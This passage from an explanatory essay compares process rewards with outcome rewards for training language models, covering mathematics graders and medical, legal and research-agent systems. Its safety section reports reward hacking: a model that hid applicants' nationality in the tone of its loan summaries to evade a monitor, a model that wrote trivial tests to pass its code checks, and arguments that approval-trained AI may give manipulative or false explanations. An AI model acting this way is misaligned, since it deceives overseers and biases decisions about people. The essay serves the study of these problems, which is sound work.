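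This does not contradict Lightman and colleagues, who used their process reward model only to choose among finished solutions. The DeepSeek team agreed that such models do this well. Long training is a harder test, because any text that fools the reward model earns reward and becomes more common.

The same problem affects graders of final results. For general requests with no definite answer, DeepSeek trained its later R1 model with rewards from a model of human preferences. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead R1 to exploit that grader too. Outcome rewards also left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, with English and Chinese sometimes mixed in one solution. Rewarding consistent language fixed this but made performance slightly worse.

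By November 2025, DeepSeek was training graders of reasoning again. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain that final answers cannot supply a reward when the task is to prove a theorem, and that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs. They had mathematicians score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a grader to list each proof's faults and predict the score. Its reward was

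1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

A grader, too, could reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. It could earn full marks by predicting 0.5 for a flawed proof while citing a fault that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. With its feedback, the average quality of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. The second grader also measured that improvement, so the figure may overstate it.

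The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If the model wrote a worthless proof and described its faults accurately, it earned 0.24, but if it called the same proof perfect, it earned nothing. The finished system, using a great deal of computing power, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

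Shao and colleagues used a grader that read a whole proof and gave it one score, so they did not have to define a step. They also automated most of the labelling. The grader examined each new proof many times, and other checks confirmed or rejected the faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely.

### Medicine, law and research reports

In 2026, several teams applied process rewards to expert work. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to search for medical evidence and answer exam questions. Clinicians helped write criteria for five parts of the work: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. An AI judge scored each step on the relevant criteria. This scores the handling of sources separately from the reasoning about them, so a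 model can earn credit for finding a relevant study and lose credit for misapplying its result.

| Reward | Smaller model's accuracy | Larger model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answer, plus one process score for the whole attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final answer, plus a process score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Step scores raised accuracy by nearly six points on average over outcome rewards alone. A single process score for the whole attempt hardly helped, which supports Lightman and colleagues' view that showing where the reasoning went wrong matters. But the advantage of step scores shrank to one or two points when the models had first been trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The larger model's score for applying evidence rose from 23 to 41 out of 100, but it still failed most of the criteria.

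Two other medical systems address weaknesses of step rewards. *MedCEG* (2025) compares a model's reasoning with a map of the clinical evidence in the case and gives credit for covering the essential concepts. This can penalise omissions, but, as with *Pell*, only if someone already knows what the reasoning should include. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) allows for several valid routes through a medical guideline, so a model does not lose credit for choosing one over another. It gives the process reward only if the final answer is correct.

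For Chinese law, *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer's contents separately from its reasoning. The *Element* score covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision, and the *Chain* score covers the order, completeness, correctness and economy of the argument. A third score covers writing style. Training on each score improved the corresponding quality. To test the Element score, the team used a reward model trained on it to choose among answers from several models. This raised the average result on five legal tasks from 49.6 to 66.3, but a general-purpose reward model reached 68.0, so the test does not show that the legal criteria improved the choice of answers.

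*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) combines a reward for predicting a defendant's sentence with one for identifying the factors behind it, such as the amount of money involved and whether the defendant confessed.

Developers of research agents have gone furthest in rewarding citations separately. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a citation reward that gives 60% of its weight to content, including whether cited passages support the claims, and 40% to structure. An AI judge compares each statement with the cited passage. Its instructions count a statement as "fully supported" if the passage supplies *most* of the information, so a statement with one false detail could still get that rating. The judge is given only one statement and its passages at a time, so it can't assess whether the report's conclusion follows from its statements.

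It is also unclear how much a separate citation reward adds. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a research agent with both a citation reward and broader criteria for good reports. Halfway through training, the researchers split the agent into two copies and turned off the citation reward for one. At the end of training, that copy averaged 61.2 on four tests, compared with 60.6 for the other. The agent may already have learned to cite properly before the split, so the experiment does not show that the reward was useless from the start.

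Other designs reward citations as part of an argument. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward search agents for covering the parts of a question, grounding them in sources and connecting the evidence. Combining this reward with an outcome reward worked better than the outcome reward alone and discouraged shortcuts. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) rewards an earlier stage, the research plan, for features such as the breadth of its searches and the reuse of evidence.

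### The safety case

Ought argues for supervising process because outcome data is scarce and also because it is safer. Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward something that usually goes with it. In one of Ought's examples, an AI that advises a business is rewarded according to measured returns. A capable adviser could get more reward by tampering with the measurements than by giving good advice. If people instead judge each proposal in advance by whether it makes sense, tampering with later results does not increase the adviser's reward.

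Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers would not want if they understood it. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it:

reward now + expected later rewards.

Under MONA, an overseer's forecast replaces the later rewards:

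reward now + the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be.

The model can still carry out long plans, but training reinforces only the parts that looked sensible to the overseer beforehand.

In one experiment, a model reviewed loan applications in two stages. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

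Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that passed the monitor and still used nationality, which it hid in the tone of its summaries. It wrote that a Welsh teacher had a very low debt-to-income ratio, and that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. Changing only the nationality on an application changed this model's decisions, but not those of the model trained with MONA, which received the same rewards at each stage. A careful reviewer could have noticed that the favourable summary was wrong, since the Welsh teacher's expenses used up almost all her income, but neither summary mentioned that nationality had influenced it.

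In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thorough they were. Ordinary training led it to write tests that almost any program would pass, so it received high rewards for bad programs. The model trained with MONA received lower rewards but wrote better programs.

Scoring each step was therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking, since both versions had step rewards and only the one that ignored later consequences behaved as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues let the overseer's approval depend on what another model decided after reading the summary, the hidden signals about nationality came back. FaithMed also lacks MONA's protection, because its training passes the reward for the final answer back to every earlier step.

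MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering the user. Farquhar and colleagues thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended trying closer monitoring first. They developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people might not be able to follow.

### Costs, gaming and better methods

People rarely need to label every step now. AI judges did most of the scoring in the newer systems, and one of FaithMed's judges was a small, cheap Google model. This saves money, but the errors the judge misses matter more. Yu and colleagues point out that a trained grader may approve invalid steps, and that a model can exploit superficial patterns in what the grader approves. For programming, they suggest running the code and using the results to guide a model's criticism of its own plan, but Dana's lawyer cannot test a memo this way.

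A model can also game a human grader. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an Alignment Forum essay, accepts that an AI trained on approval has no incentive to seize resources for use in later steps. But it expects the AI's explanations to become more elaborate and then manipulative, or plainly false where the auditors can't check them. The experiments on human reviewers make this more plausible, because well-written explanations led people to accept wrong answers even though the models hadn't been trained to persuade them.

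According to the essay, this training would also make the AI perform much worse. An AI trained this way optimises only for how its next step would look in an audit, whether or not the project succeeds. If a good step depends on months of earlier work, the auditor has to understand all of that work to recognise that the step is good, and the audit may become as hard as the project.

Human approval may also rule out methods that people have not thought of. The DeepSeek team left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer judging moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. Ought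 concedes that training on results can almost always improve performance on any single measure, and that such training replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language.

This objection is strongest where the result can be trusted. Go has exact rules for winning, so a strange move that wins is a good move. If an AI proposed a strange reading of *Harlan* and the company never went to court, nobody would learn whether the reading was brilliant or wrong. The company would then have good reason to prefer an argument its lawyer could follow.

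### Where answers cannot be checked

Outcome rewards probably work better in mathematics than they would in most expert work. Uesato and colleagues note that a wrong step in a mathematics problem usually spoils the answer, so rewarding right answers also rewards good reasoning to some extent. In other work, an AI can improve the measured result by behaving badly, for example by manipulating users into reporting that they are satisfied.

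Suppose that 30% of a model's solutions are sound and always reach the right answer. If faulty solutions to an arithmetic problem reach it only 5% of the time, the share of rewarded solutions that are sound is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.90.

On a yes-or-no question such as whether a court would enforce Dana's clause, faulty arguments might be right half the time. The share then falls to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 0.46.

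More than half of the rewarded memos would contain bad reasoning, even with a perfect answer key.

That strengthens the case for process rewards in law, but it does not show that they work there. The graders in *DeepSeekMath-V2* learned from mathematicians who could say whether a proof was complete. Experts who judge research proposals or legal arguments disagree much more, and a grader trained on their scores will learn their preferences along with their knowledge. FaithMed's gains came on exam questions with known answers, where an outcome reward also guided the training. They therefore support adding step rewards to an answer key more strongly than using step rewards without one.
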